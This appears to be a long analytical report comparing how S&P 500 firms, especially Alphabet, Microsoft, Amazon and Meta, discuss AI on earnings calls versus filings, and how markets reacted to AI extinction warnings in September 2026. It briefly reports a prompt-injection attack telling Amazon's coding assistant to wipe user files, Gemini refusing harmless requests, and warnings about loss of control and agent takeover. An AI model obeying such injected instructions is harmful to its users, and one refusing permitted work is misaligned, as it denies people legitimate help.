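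Butters also compares the share prices of companies that cite AI with those of the rest, and which group does better keeps changing. In December 2025, Butters found that the companies citing AI had risen 13.9% on average since the start of the year, against 5.7% for the others. Three months later, Butters (2026) reported in *More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited "AI"* that they had gained less than the others since the end of December, 1.5% against 5.6%. By June they were ahead again on average, 13.1% to 7.7%, but behind on the median, 5.5% to 6.2%, which suggests that a few large gains raised the average. These are raw price changes, not abnormal returns, so they cannot show whether investors reward a company for talking about AI.

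### Optimistic, and mostly about the future

In *AI Optimism and Uncertainty*, first published in September 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that the number of sentences mentioning AI on earnings calls grew more than fivefold within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025). More than 30% of the sentences were optimistic, 10% were pessimistic and the rest were neutral. Companies also expressed more uncertainty about AI after ChatGPT's release. Neither uncertainty nor pessimism is necessarily about safety, since an executive may be worried that a rival's chatbot will take customers.

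*AI and Productivity* (2026), a larger study also from the St. Louis Fed, shows what this optimism is about. It covers about 490,000 call transcripts from 5,198 listed US companies between 2000 and 2025. The researchers pulled out every sentence with a word such as "efficiency" and gave it, with the sentences on either side, to a small open-source language model. The model discarded irrelevant sentences, such as one about a "productive meeting", and labeled the rest by whether the speaker was also talking about AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the change was in the past, present or future.

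About 95% of the AI sentences described productivity as rising, and about 95% referred to future gains. Both figures were about 75% for the other sentences. The post includes no check of the model's accuracy, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the difference between the two groups is large. Executives were usually upbeat about productivity whatever the cause, and more often when they were discussing AI.

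By the end of 2025, roughly 15% of sentences about productivity on earnings calls mentioned AI. The vocabulary has become more practical, with "using AI" and "AI tools" replacing the "generative AI" of 2023, but companies were as likely in 2025 as two years earlier to describe the gains as still to come.

### The Financial Times comparison

In September 2025 the Financial Times compared how S&P 500 companies discussed AI on earnings calls and in annual reports. The analysis appears in The Irish Times' *Top companies keep talking about AI*. Reporters used AI tools to find mentions of AI in the call transcripts and reports and categorize them, then checked the results.

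In the previous twelve months, 374 companies mentioned AI on earnings calls. This is consistent with FactSet's lower numbers, because the count includes companies that raised AI on only one of their four calls. The software classified 87% of the calls as wholly positive, with no concerns expressed.

The annual reports were much more negative about AI. More than half of the companies in the index named cybersecurity as an AI risk in 2024. The second most common worry was that the company's own AI projects would fail, and 174 reports raised legal and regulatory concerns. Lululemon warned that advanced AI could expose its transaction data, and PepsiCo warned that its use of AI could lead to claims of copyright infringement. Match, the online dating group, went further than most and wrote that the use of AI "has been known to result in" incidents involving users' personal data. Nearly all of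 these warnings use the liability frame, though Match did mention the people whose data was at stake.

If 374 of about 500 companies discussed AI on calls and more than 250 warned of cyber risk in their filings, at least 120 must have done both.

The analysis's figures for calls and filings are hard to compare directly, because the 87% is a share of calls and the filing figures refer to companies. The newspaper also doesn't say what share of filings were entirely positive about AI. Annual reports have a section for risk factors, and calls have no equivalent. Elsewhere in their filings, companies readily promoted their use of AI. Paycom, a payroll company, called AI an "important differentiator" in winning and keeping clients. Huntington Ingalls, a military supplier, described applying AI to battlefield decisions, a use with obvious dangers for other people.

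The 87% figure is also hard to reconcile with the earlier St. Louis result that one AI sentence in ten was pessimistic. If pessimistic sentences were spread randomly, a call with ten sentences about AI would have only a 35% chance of containing none (0.9¹⁰). Either a small number of companies express most of the concern, or the newspaper's software missed mild concerns. The two studies also cover different years and different sets of companies. It is safer to conclude that concern about AI is uncommon on calls than to rely on the exact 87% figure.

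### No count of safety talk

No one appears to have published a count of how often safety, misuse, alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) or AI incidents come up on earnings calls. FactSet searches only for "AI". S&P Global's keywords include recession, inflation and sustainability as well as AI, but don't appear to include a safety term. The St. Louis researchers measured optimism and productivity. The Financial Times recorded whether a call contained any concern, but didn't report how many of those concerns were about harm to anyone.

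The closest figure comes from SEC filings rather than earnings calls. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) found that 29 companies had referred in filings since 2023 to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. These mentions are not necessarily warnings.

A keyword search would be a poor way to fill the gap, because on most calls "safety" means factory accidents or a drug's side effects, "alignment" means agreement among managers, and an "incident" may be a warehouse fire. The St. Louis method would work better. A researcher could extract every sentence about AI and have a model label whether the speaker describes harm, who suffers it, and whether it has already happened. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether the calls that express some concern (13% by the newspaper's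 figures) discuss AI causing harm or only AI falling short of expectations.

### Why the two channels differ

The most obvious explanation is that companies are legally required to disclose their risks in annual reports, which makes filings more cautious than a sales pitch, as the Financial Times analysis points out. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* counted 55 large companies that used an AI term in their annual reports for 2019 and 444 for 2024. It treats those passages as a guide to which companies might face regulators or shareholder suits.

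Fear of lawsuits cannot fully explain why companies mention AI risk, though. Shareholder suits are much rarer in the United Kingdom, yet the largest British companies do so in their annual reports about as often as large American ones. The duty to list risks seems to matter more than the threat of a suit.

The law also doesn't explain why executives are so optimistic on earnings calls, because fraud law covers calls as well as filings. It does make optimistic forecasts less legally risky than claims about the past, since the safe harbor protects only forecasts. The AI washing cases punished claims about what a product already did. The St. Louis Fed found that about 95% of what executives say about AI and productivity is about the future. A careful lawyer would steer a client towards such forecasts, but the economists did not test whether legal risk explains the pattern, and new technology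 would attract many forecasts anyway.

Another explanation is that analysts on a call are trying to forecast earnings, so executives talk about what affects the forecast, including bad news. Estrada (2025), in *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade*, reports that the word "uncertainty" came up on 415 S&P 500 calls in the spring 2025 earnings season, amid tariffs, then on 282 and 201 in the following two seasons. Tariffs raise costs within months, while a serious AI accident may never happen, so an analyst has little reason to include one in next quarter's forecast.

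This does more to explain why AI dangers seldom come up than to explain the tone in which companies discuss them. Executives choose the subjects of their prepared remarks before anyone asks a question. To separate the analysts' influence from the executives', a researcher would have to compare the scripted part of the call with the answers, and neither FactSet's counts nor the Financial Times figures do this. If concerns turned up mainly in answers, the analysts' lack of interest would explain much of their rarity. If they were missing even when analysts asked, the companies would be avoiding the subject.

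Executives may also mean what they say. The best test is whether they spend money accordingly. *AI Hype or Reality* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, October 2024) found that the surge in talk about AI had no matching rise in capital and research spending. The correlation between talk and spending has since strengthened, according to Allwork.Space's *AI may be erasing the value of its own productivity gains* (2026).

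The evidence for the change comes from the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment* (2026), by Kalyani and Huiyu Li. They took the sentences on each call that contained one of 14 phrases, such as "neural network" or "ChatGPT", and scored the call as follows:

AI sentiment = (positive words − negative words in AI sentences) ÷ all sentences in the call

A call of 400 sentences with 15 positive and three negative words in its AI passages scores 0.03. A company counts as AI-positive in a quarter if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all calls since 2012. The method is crude, because "Our AI catches more fraud" would probably lose a point for "fraud" although the claim is positive. Still, the share of AI-positive companies rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% by the third quarter of 2025.

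In the first three quarters of 2025, investment in buildings and equipment grew about 25 percentage points faster at AI-positive companies than at others. It grew 11% at AI-positive companies, and the largest 1% of companies by assets accounted for 10 of those 11 percentage points, with most of that coming from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many other companies that praised AI did not invest much more than before.

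Investment in equipment is strong evidence of sincerity at the four giants, but weak evidence either way about other companies. A retailer that rents AI from Microsoft, for example, records the cost as a running expense rather than as investment in equipment. The upbeat mood on calls was also general. A Washington Post analysis in Idaho Business Review's *What do execs really think of the economy* (2026) found that executives used "strengthen" much more and "volatility" much less in autumn 2025 than in the summer, and that they expected AI to be a main source of gains. Over the same period, the American public grew gloomier about the economy.

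Executives' statements outside earnings calls mostly fit the view that their optimism is sincere. Estrada cites a survey of 200 finance chiefs at large US companies, in which 66% expected significant returns from AI within two years but only 14% reported meaningful value at the time. The St. Louis Fed found the same high expectations for the future on earnings calls. Some of the optimism may come from executives not knowing how their employees use AI. Aditya Challapally of the MIT Media Lab, who led research on workplace AI pilots in 2025, told the Financial Times that executives often described an internal tool as very successful when employees were not using it.

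Optimism about profits doesn't explain why executives rarely voice concern about AI on earnings calls, because they can expect AI both to make money and to cause trouble. Most executives in the Conference Board's survey counted cybersecurity among their company's main AI risks. Their optimism seems real, but the rules for filings and the interests of analysts better explain why these concerns appear in annual reports but rarely on calls.

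## Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta: calls and filings compared

Someone has to read the transcripts of earnings calls to learn whether analysts ask about the dangers of AI and what executives say about them in the question-and-answer session, because keyword counts don't show either. Alphabet is the most useful large company to start with, because it builds leading AI models, offers them to a billion people, rents them to other businesses, runs driverless taxis and sells cybersecurity. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each do some of these things.

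### Alphabet's written warnings

Alphabet has warned investors about the ethics of AI since its annual report for 2018, in which it wrote that products using AI could raise ethical and legal problems and so damage its brands. In its report for 2023 it went further, warning that unintended uses of its AI tools could harm human rights, privacy and employment.

Few companies mention harm of that kind, though a passing reference to "employment" hardly contradicts the Maastricht finding on job losses.

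After this list of other people's interests, Alphabet warned of claims, lawsuits, damage to its own brand and closer attention from regulators. That puts the warning in the liability frame. The company named no product, past incident or precaution in the passage. An investor learns that Alphabet has thought of the danger, but not how likely it is or what it would cost. Under the British study's grading, a warning like this would rank as moderate at best.

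### The call of February 4, 2026

On Alphabet's fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call, the words an investor worried about AI might listen for came up a total of four times.

| Word | Times | Who used it, and about what | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | Sundar Pichai, on Waymo's driverless taxis | Advantage, loosely |
| Security | 2 | Pichai, on AI for cloud customers; Anat Ashkenazi, on cybersecurity services | Advantage |
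| Responsible | 1 | Ashkenazi, on investing "in a fiscally responsible way" | None |
| Misuse | 0 | | |

Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, named cybersecurity among the services driving growth in the cloud business. This was the clearest use of the advantage frame on the call, because she connected security to revenue.

Nobody presented AI safety as a cost or a legal risk, although Ashkenazi explained Alphabet's other costs in detail. She said research and development spending had risen 42% because of depreciation, pay for AI specialists and a $2.1 billion charge connected with Waymo's higher valuation. She also attributed part of a rise in administrative costs to the timing of charitable gifts. Testing models for dangerous behavior must cost Alphabet something, but she gave no figure for it and no analyst asked for one.

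Nine analysts asked 17 questions between them.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Income from search, YouTube, the Gemini app and partners | 5 |
| Gemini's competitive position, AI chips and other AI products | 4 |
| Spending, computing capacity and efficiency | 4 |
| Shopping through AI agents | 2 |
| AI's effect on the software companies that buy from Alphabet | 1 |
| What keeps the executives up at night | 1 |
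| Safety, misuse or AI incidents | 0 |

Mark Mahaney of Evercore came closest to asking about harm to others. He wondered whether AI was ruining the economics of software companies, but he was worried about Alphabet being left with a terrible set of customers.

Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked each of the executives what kept them up at night, which gave them an opening to talk about danger. Only Pichai answered. He said the top question was computing capacity, including shortages of power and land and delays among suppliers. The answer sounded sincere and was probably true, since Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital investment in 2026, about twice the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025. Analysts' narrow interests explain much of the silence about AI dangers on this call, but not all of it, because Shmulik let the executives choose the subject.

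Some of the products and practices the executives described carry obvious risks. Pichai promoted a programming tool whose agents plan and carry out complex software tasks on their own, and a browser that can act for its user. Ashkenazi said that AI agents write about half of Alphabet's code and that her finance department was deploying them to pay and reconcile invoices. She added that engineers review the code, which is the closest anyone came to describing a safeguard. She was discussing efficiency and did not say what happens if an agent pays the wrong invoice.

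Waymo is the Alphabet business where an AI mistake can most directly injure a member of the public. Pichai told investors that it had passed 20 million fully autonomous trips and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, but he gave no crash figures. The week before the call, the US road safety regulator had opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Nobody on the call mentioned the investigation. Pichai's phrase "with safety at the core" still carries little legal risk, because US courts usually treat claims this vague as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

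### The rest of Alphabet's year

Jim Friedland opened Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) on April 29 by saying that he would "quickly cover the Safe Harbor", just as he had in February. In July the company posted the chief executive's part of the next call on its blog as *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). Pichai began with a 24% rise in revenue and said that AI investments were "redefining what's possible" across the business. The public is more likely to find that post than the full transcript, but it contains only his remarks, not the analysts' questions.

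Alphabet's exposure to AI grew quickly over this period. Cloud revenue grew 48% in the last quarter of 2025, 82% in the second quarter of 2026 and 103% in the third. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports Pichai's statement in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, up from 750 million in February.

A fault can hurt more people when a product has more users, but it may still not be material to a company as profitable as Alphabet. If Gemini gave harmful advice to one user in 10,000, it would affect 100,000 people, and paying each of them $1,000 would cost Alphabet less than 0.4% of its third-quarter net income.

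### A separate call about responsibility

On November 12, two weeks after its October results, Alphabet (2026) held a separate investor call on AI responsibility and data center energy. Investors sent in questions beforehand, and Nathalia Valdes of investor relations grouped them by theme and read them out. David Bledin, who leads the Responsible AI team, answered the seven questions about AI, and another specialist answered the other seven. Nobody from outside the company spoke, so investors could not ask follow-up questions.

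Bledin explained how Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, decides whether a product is ready, using a process called RAISE (Responsible AI at Scale). The product team completes a risk assessment in the same software it uses for releases. The level of risk determines which tests the team has to run. A health product, for instance, needs health evaluations supported by Google's own clinicians. Shortly before release, the team has to attest that it has met the requirements and document how. After release, staff monitor the product and can cut off users who repeatedly try to defeat its safeguards.

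Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers the most serious risks. Google measures what a new model can do, and stricter reviews and safeguards apply when the model reaches a set level of capability. Bledin listed cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. He also named misalignment, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions. None of these came up on the February call except cybersecurity, which Ashkenazi had mentioned as something Alphabet sells.

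Bledin was asked who can delay a launch when teams disagree, and how often they do it. He said product owners are responsible for both a product's commercial success and its risks. If a severe risk remains after they have done what they can, the Trust and Compliance Committee, a group of senior executives, decides whether to launch. He was less specific about frequency, saying that outright delays over unresolved disputes are "pretty rare" because development schedules already allow time for safety work.

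That could mean that reviewers catch problems early enough to avoid a fight at the end, or that the people who profit from a launch usually win the argument. Bledin did not say how many launches the committee had examined, changed or stopped, which would help investors decide which explanation is right.

His answer also excludes the cost frame. If safety work is part of the schedule, investors can't see how much time or money it takes. Bledin also rejected the idea of a cost more directly, calling innovation and safety "not a zero-sum tradeoff". He preferred the advantage frame, calling trust "a core strategic differentiator" and saying that a good balance between boldness and responsibility earns the user trust that long-term commercial success requires. Like Pichai on Waymo, he offered no customer or sale as evidence.

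Bledin said that Google reviews hundreds of generative AI launches across the company every year, and that every commercial launch using AI must go through the process. On the February call, however, Pichai told investors that Google had made more than 250 launches in a single quarter within AI Mode and AI Overviews, two features that put AI answers into search. At that rate, these two features alone would account for about a thousand launches a year. The most likely explanation is that Pichai was counting small changes that Google reviews together or treats as part of an earlier launch. If so, "every launch" covers less than it seems to, and an analyst on a call open to questions could have asked which changes need their own review.

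The same products sounded quite different on the two calls. In February, shopping through AI agents was presented as a source of growth, and Pichai looked forward to "seamless" purchases. In November, Bledin said that an agent must stop and get the user's explicit confirmation before it completes a payment, deletes data or sends a message. Pichai also listed Personal Intelligence among January's launches in February, while Bledin explained in November that Gemini cannot draw on a user's email or calendar until the user connects each app. The statements are compatible, but an investor who followed only the earnings call heard about the convenience and not the controls, which probably make the product a little slower to use.

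Friedland read no safe harbor notice on the November call, but a notice would have protected few of Bledin's statements because most of them described what Google already does. Bledin said, for example, that Alphabet does not train its generative models on raw personal data from Gmail, Drive, Calendar or Photos. A claim that specific carries more legal risk than Pichai's general praise in February.

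None of the questions that Valdes read out concerned the warnings of human extinction that were widely reported in September. Investors may have submitted questions about them that Alphabet merged into a broader theme or left out, so the transcript shows only what the company chose to answer. Bledin came closest to the subject when he said that AI models had grown more capable over the past few months and that new policy proposals had followed. He said Alphabet was studying the proposals, including how they would affect its business. He supported a federal framework for the most advanced models in place of separate state laws.

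The energy half of the call covered harm to other people in much more detail. Amanda Peterson Corio, who runs energy and power for Google, told investors how its data centers would affect other people's electricity bills. In Arkansas, she said, a utility's own modeling shows savings of more than $2.1 billion for its 738,000 customers, or about $2,800 each. In Minnesota, another utility estimates a net benefit of $1.1 billion between 2028 and 2043. Google was glad to publicize these benefits, and a resident worried about noise or water might want other figures. But Bledin gave no comparable figures for AI, such as injuries avoided, the number of incidents or the rate of harmful answers.

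Local politics probably explains the difference. Valdes asked Corio how Google was managing the risk of local bans on new data centers after the November elections. People who live near a planned site can stop Alphabet from building there, so their objections directly affect its growth. Someone harmed by a chatbot's dangerous advice can usually put pressure on the company only afterward, through a court, a regulator or a reporter.

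### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Microsoft held its results call on October 28, the same day as Alphabet. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers who pay for the Copilot assistant by usage grew more than 75% over the quarter, and that usage of AI agents on GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, more than doubled. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told investors that spending would rise as agents took on "higher-value work".

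This way of charging gives Microsoft a small incentive to avoid some safeguards. When customers pay for what an agent does, a check that makes the agent wait for a person also delays the sale. Safeguards could offset some of this effect, since customers might use agents more if they trusted them.

Millward's article appeared in CRN, a trade publication for businesses that resell technology, whose readers care most about billing. Reporters covering results have little reason to mention a question about human extinction unless the answer is startling. This article therefore cannot show whether any analyst asked about the September warnings on that call, and news reports of Amazon's and Meta's calls that month have the same limitation.

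Microsoft has a large security business but has also failed to keep its own services secure. In January 2023 it told investors that its security business had taken in more than $20 billion over the previous year. That summer it disclosed that Chinese hackers had entered the email accounts of senior US officials through its cloud service. A US government review board concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. Chief executive Satya Nadella responded by telling investors that Microsoft would put security above all else, and the company tied part of its top executives' pay to security.

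On a call, a promise like Nadella's is both an answer to a liability and an advertisement, because the customers who worry about hackers are the ones who buy security products. An investor cannot tell from the promise alone whether Microsoft is repairing a weakness or selling a product, and it may well be doing both.

Microsoft's annual reports describe the dangers of AI more broadly than its calls usually do. In recent years the company has warned that poor AI development, by Microsoft or by others, could harm individuals, customers or society. Like Alphabet, it presents harm to society as a risk to its own business, in this case because the harm could lower acceptance of its AI products.

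Amazon has also used security to compare itself with rivals. When an analyst asked about the cloud business on its July 2025 earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said Amazon had a much better security record than other providers, some of which seemed to have trouble almost every month. Hackers had just exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, so listeners could easily guess that he meant Microsoft.

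Jassy made his comparison with Microsoft at an awkward time. Earlier that month, someone had slipped a hidden instruction into Amazon's own AI coding assistant, telling it to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said the instruction did not work and no customer lost anything, so the incident was probably immaterial, and Jassy had no duty to raise it. But it was more relevant to AI safety than a general comparison with Microsoft, because an attacker had got harmful instructions into a tool that Amazon distributes to programmers.

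Claims like Jassy's are about security against attackers, which is only part of safety. A cloud company can block every attacker and still sell a model that gives dangerous answers to legitimate users. Investors hear much more about security, partly because customers pay for it separately. Google agreed in 2025 to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security company. Nobody buys a chatbot's safe answers as a separate product, so finance chiefs have no revenue from them to report.

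Meta has no comparable security business and has earned nearly all its money from advertising. Its clearest statement about harm to users concerns its social networks. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) told investors that several US trials over youth-related issues were scheduled for the year and "may ultimately result in a material loss". The statement is not specific to AI, and the company did not estimate the loss.

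Few companies put a warning about harm to the public beside their forecasts for spending and tax. Meta did so once the trials had dates. This fits the legal test for uncertain events, because a trial in a few months is much more likely to cost the company money than an accident with no predictable date. Meta will probably add AI dangers to the same part of its results when a large enough case about a chatbot approaches a verdict. The warning mentions "youth-related issues" and Meta's potential loss, but not the young people themselves.

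### Alphabet's share price and AI errors

Commentators often say that investors punish AI mistakes, and they usually cite Alphabet as the example. On February 8, 2023, Reuters reported that an advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot, contained a wrong answer. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken it in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

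The S&P 500 fell 1.1% on the same day. If Alphabet's shares tend to move 1.1 times as much as the market, the expected fall was about 1.2% and the abnormal return was about −6.5%, which is well outside an ordinary day's movement. Investors were therefore reacting to something other than the market's fall.

Investors had other news to react to besides the wrong answer. Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with a ChatGPT-style chatbot the day before, and on February 8 Google held an event in Paris that many viewers found thin. The size of the drop also depends on the starting date. Alphabet's shares had risen more than 4% on February 7, just after the company announced Bard, so by the close on February 8 they were only about 3.4% below their level of two days earlier. They then fell more than 4% on February 9. Investors seem to have changed their minds about whether Google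 could compete with Microsoft, with the advertisement as one piece of evidence. The mistake about the telescope was itself harmless.

A year later, the link between an error and a fall in Alphabet's shares was less clear. On February 22, 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, after users found that it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Alphabet's shares rose about 1% that day, while the market rose about 2%. They were nearly flat on Friday, then fell 4.4% on Monday, February 26, when the market slipped 0.4%, an abnormal return of about −4%.

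The dispute over the pictures had grown over the weekend, and some commentators were asking whether Google's leaders had lost control of its AI products. That may well explain Monday's fall, but two trading days passed between the announcement and the fall, so other explanations are possible.

Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. If investors were punishing Google, it was for a badly designed precaution, and a company could as easily respond by taking fewer precautions as by taking better ones.

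An error from May 2024 gets much less attention in this argument. Soon after Google added AI Overviews to its US search results, the feature advised one user to put glue on pizza and told another to eat a small rock every day. This error was the most dangerous of the three, since somebody could have followed the advice. Alphabet's shares moved less than 2% each day that week.

Alphabet's shares dropped more than 10% in after-hours trading on October 28, 2026, as Love and Alba (2026) reported in *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*. The drop had nothing to do with an AI error. The headline is wrong about sales, which rose 25% to $127.58 billion. The word "fall" may refer to sales falling short of forecasts, which is a common reason for a share to drop.

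Operating income, the profit from running the business, also rose, by 30%. Net income fell 24%, mainly because Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on shares it holds in other companies, after gaining $10.73 billion on them a year earlier. This $19.4 billion swing was more than twice the fall in net income. Ronen Mendezitsky (2026), in a Hebrew article whose title means *Google's revenue jumped 25%, but the share plunged 10%*, linked the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX. He also pointed to lower earnings from AI Mode and to negative cash flow, after Alphabet generated $73.3 billion in free cash flow in 2025.

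The timing strongly suggests that the results caused the fall, because the shares dropped within about two hours of the market's close. This doesn't show that investors had dismissed the September warnings, since they had known about them for weeks and any effect would already have been in the price. An after-hours price is also a poor basis for calculating an abnormal return, because few people trade then and the rest of the market has not yet responded.

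The October fall, which followed news about profits and spending, was larger than the falls after the Bard mistake and the Gemini pictures. Such news can also raise Alphabet's shares by as much. In April 2024, two months after the trouble over the pictures, they rose about 10% in a day when the company reported strong results and announced its first dividend.

To test the claim properly, a researcher would have to list AI errors without looking at share prices, including the many forgotten ones, and grade each by how much harm it could do. People instead find the falls they cite by starting with a large drop and looking for a mistake made around the same time.

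## September 2026: extinction warnings in the business press

In September 2026 AI shares fell on safety warnings from people who build AI, although no AI product had failed. The warnings began with a resignation.

### The resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, "and gambling with our lives". He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large AI model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report his resignation. According to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a personal newsletter, the post had 104 million views by the next day.

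Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. The trade-site article *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (State of AI, 2026) quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

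Hubinger also said that current models pose little risk and that the concern was about future systems that can improve themselves. State of AI notes that most headlines omitted this. The summary at the top of *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the morning after the resignation, includes Hubinger's agreement and the missing plan but not the reassurance about current models. The 10% figure is an informed guess, and some researchers put the chance near zero.

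Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and reporters expected its prospectus within weeks. Bankers were discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion. State of AI soon pointed out that if Anthropic described the danger as Hubinger had, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers and hostile senators a signed document admitting that its main product might be catastrophic. If it used milder words, a senior employee would be on record contradicting the filing, which matters when a company is strictly liable for material misstatements. State of AI predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe the risk of extinction as risks of regulation, reputational damage and lawsuits, which is the liability frame.

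On September 10, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the law firms working on the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would word the risk, and offered a satirical draft in which management considers the collapse of civilization "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". Two of the jokes are close to warnings a lawyer might write. One is "We do not know how our products work", and the other is that employees may frighten the public on social media and may leave if the company stops them. Anthropic published its actual wording in its prospectus that autumn.

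### The call to slow down

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies "must slow the pace" of improvement in their models. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) lists his reasons as loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. His most concrete warning was that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet.

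Sam Altman of OpenAI replied "I agree with Dario", and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, posted "Dario is right". Altman later qualified his agreement, saying that "pacing" did not mean "stopping". The same day, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it would be "ill-advised" to do so "given everything happening with safety".

Amodei's proposals included outside evaluation of models, common safety standards and international rules, according to a Chinese article by Zheng Xutong (2026) whose title means *AI slowdown talk hits chip stocks*. Zheng also names several other insiders who had recently given warnings, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. But no company announced a change to its plans that weekend. In a television interview on Sunday, Amodei raised the concern that China might not slow down even if American companies did. President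 Trump shared this worry but concluded that the United States should concentrate on winning.

### Share prices on September 14

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, closed down 3.4% on Monday, two days after the essay appeared. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press report, and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) both give that figure. Zheng puts the loss in the company's market value at $176.6 billion.

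Shares in some of Nvidia's largest customers rose. The figures usually quoted for them are intraday, from Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026), which Fortune published at 11:26 that morning. *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives closing figures for whole sectors. These sector figures support the gains for Alphabet and Meta, which dominate communication services, a sector that finished up 2.8%. Microsoft's gain is less certain because its sector, technology, finished down 1.7%.

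| Share or index | Change | Measured at |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Close in Tokyo |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | Close |
| Micron, a maker of memory chips | −5.3% | Close |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Close |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Morning |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Close |
| Meta | +1.4% | Morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | Morning |
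| Adobe, a software company | +5.3% | Close |

The chip index figure comes from Jeong Seung-pil (2026), in a Korean report whose title means *Chip stocks plunge on Wall Street*. Xinhua described US stocks as sinking in its headline, which is a strong word for a 0.5% fall on a day when, as Choe notes, more S&P 500 shares rose than fell.

### Why a slowdown might help the chip makers' customers

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, gave Fortune the explanation that best fits the split. He said Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centers to meet demand as long as AI keeps improving quickly. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and keep earning money from what they have built. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it kept using the ones it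 already had.

Suppose a cloud company takes in $100 billion a year from its operations and spends $90 billion of it on data centers, leaving $10 billion. If it halves that spending, it keeps $55 billion and its suppliers lose $45 billion in sales. The real sums are larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion between them in 2026, according to *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (Veiga, 2026).

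Investors had been complaining about that spending for months. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet fell about 5% on one Monday in June. *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (Revell, 2026) describes how the seven largest technology companies lost $787 billion of market value in one day in July after Alphabet and Tesla reported how much they were investing, though uncertainty about the war with Iran contributed. So shareholders had reason to welcome anything that might make these companies spend less.

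This explanation doesn't account for Amazon, which planned to spend around $200 billion in 2026, more than almost any other company, and so should have gained as much as Alphabet, but fell. The timing is also hard to explain. Before the market opened, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were all slightly down, according to an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) whose title translates as *US tech leaders call for slower AI development, AI stocks fall worldwide*. Two hours into trading, Microsoft and Alphabet were up. Either investors needed the morning to think through Amodei's essay, or commentators fitted the explanation to the prices.

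Luria didn't believe the slowdown was real either, because the companies had not announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Fortune. Timothy Arcuri, who covers chip makers for the bank UBS, also did not expect a large slowdown, since the leading AI companies had just committed to big new construction projects. But he called the debate a new and significant risk factor for the chip industry, according to a German report by the Austrian press agency APA (2026) whose title means *US exchanges close with limited losses*. He thought chip shares were already so expensive that only a very good outcome for data center construction would justify them, which implies that a small increase in doubt could cause a large fall in price.

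### Other causes that day

Investors had plenty of other bad news on Monday. Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, came close to $110 a barrel after an attack shut a Saudi pipeline. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders saw about an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday.

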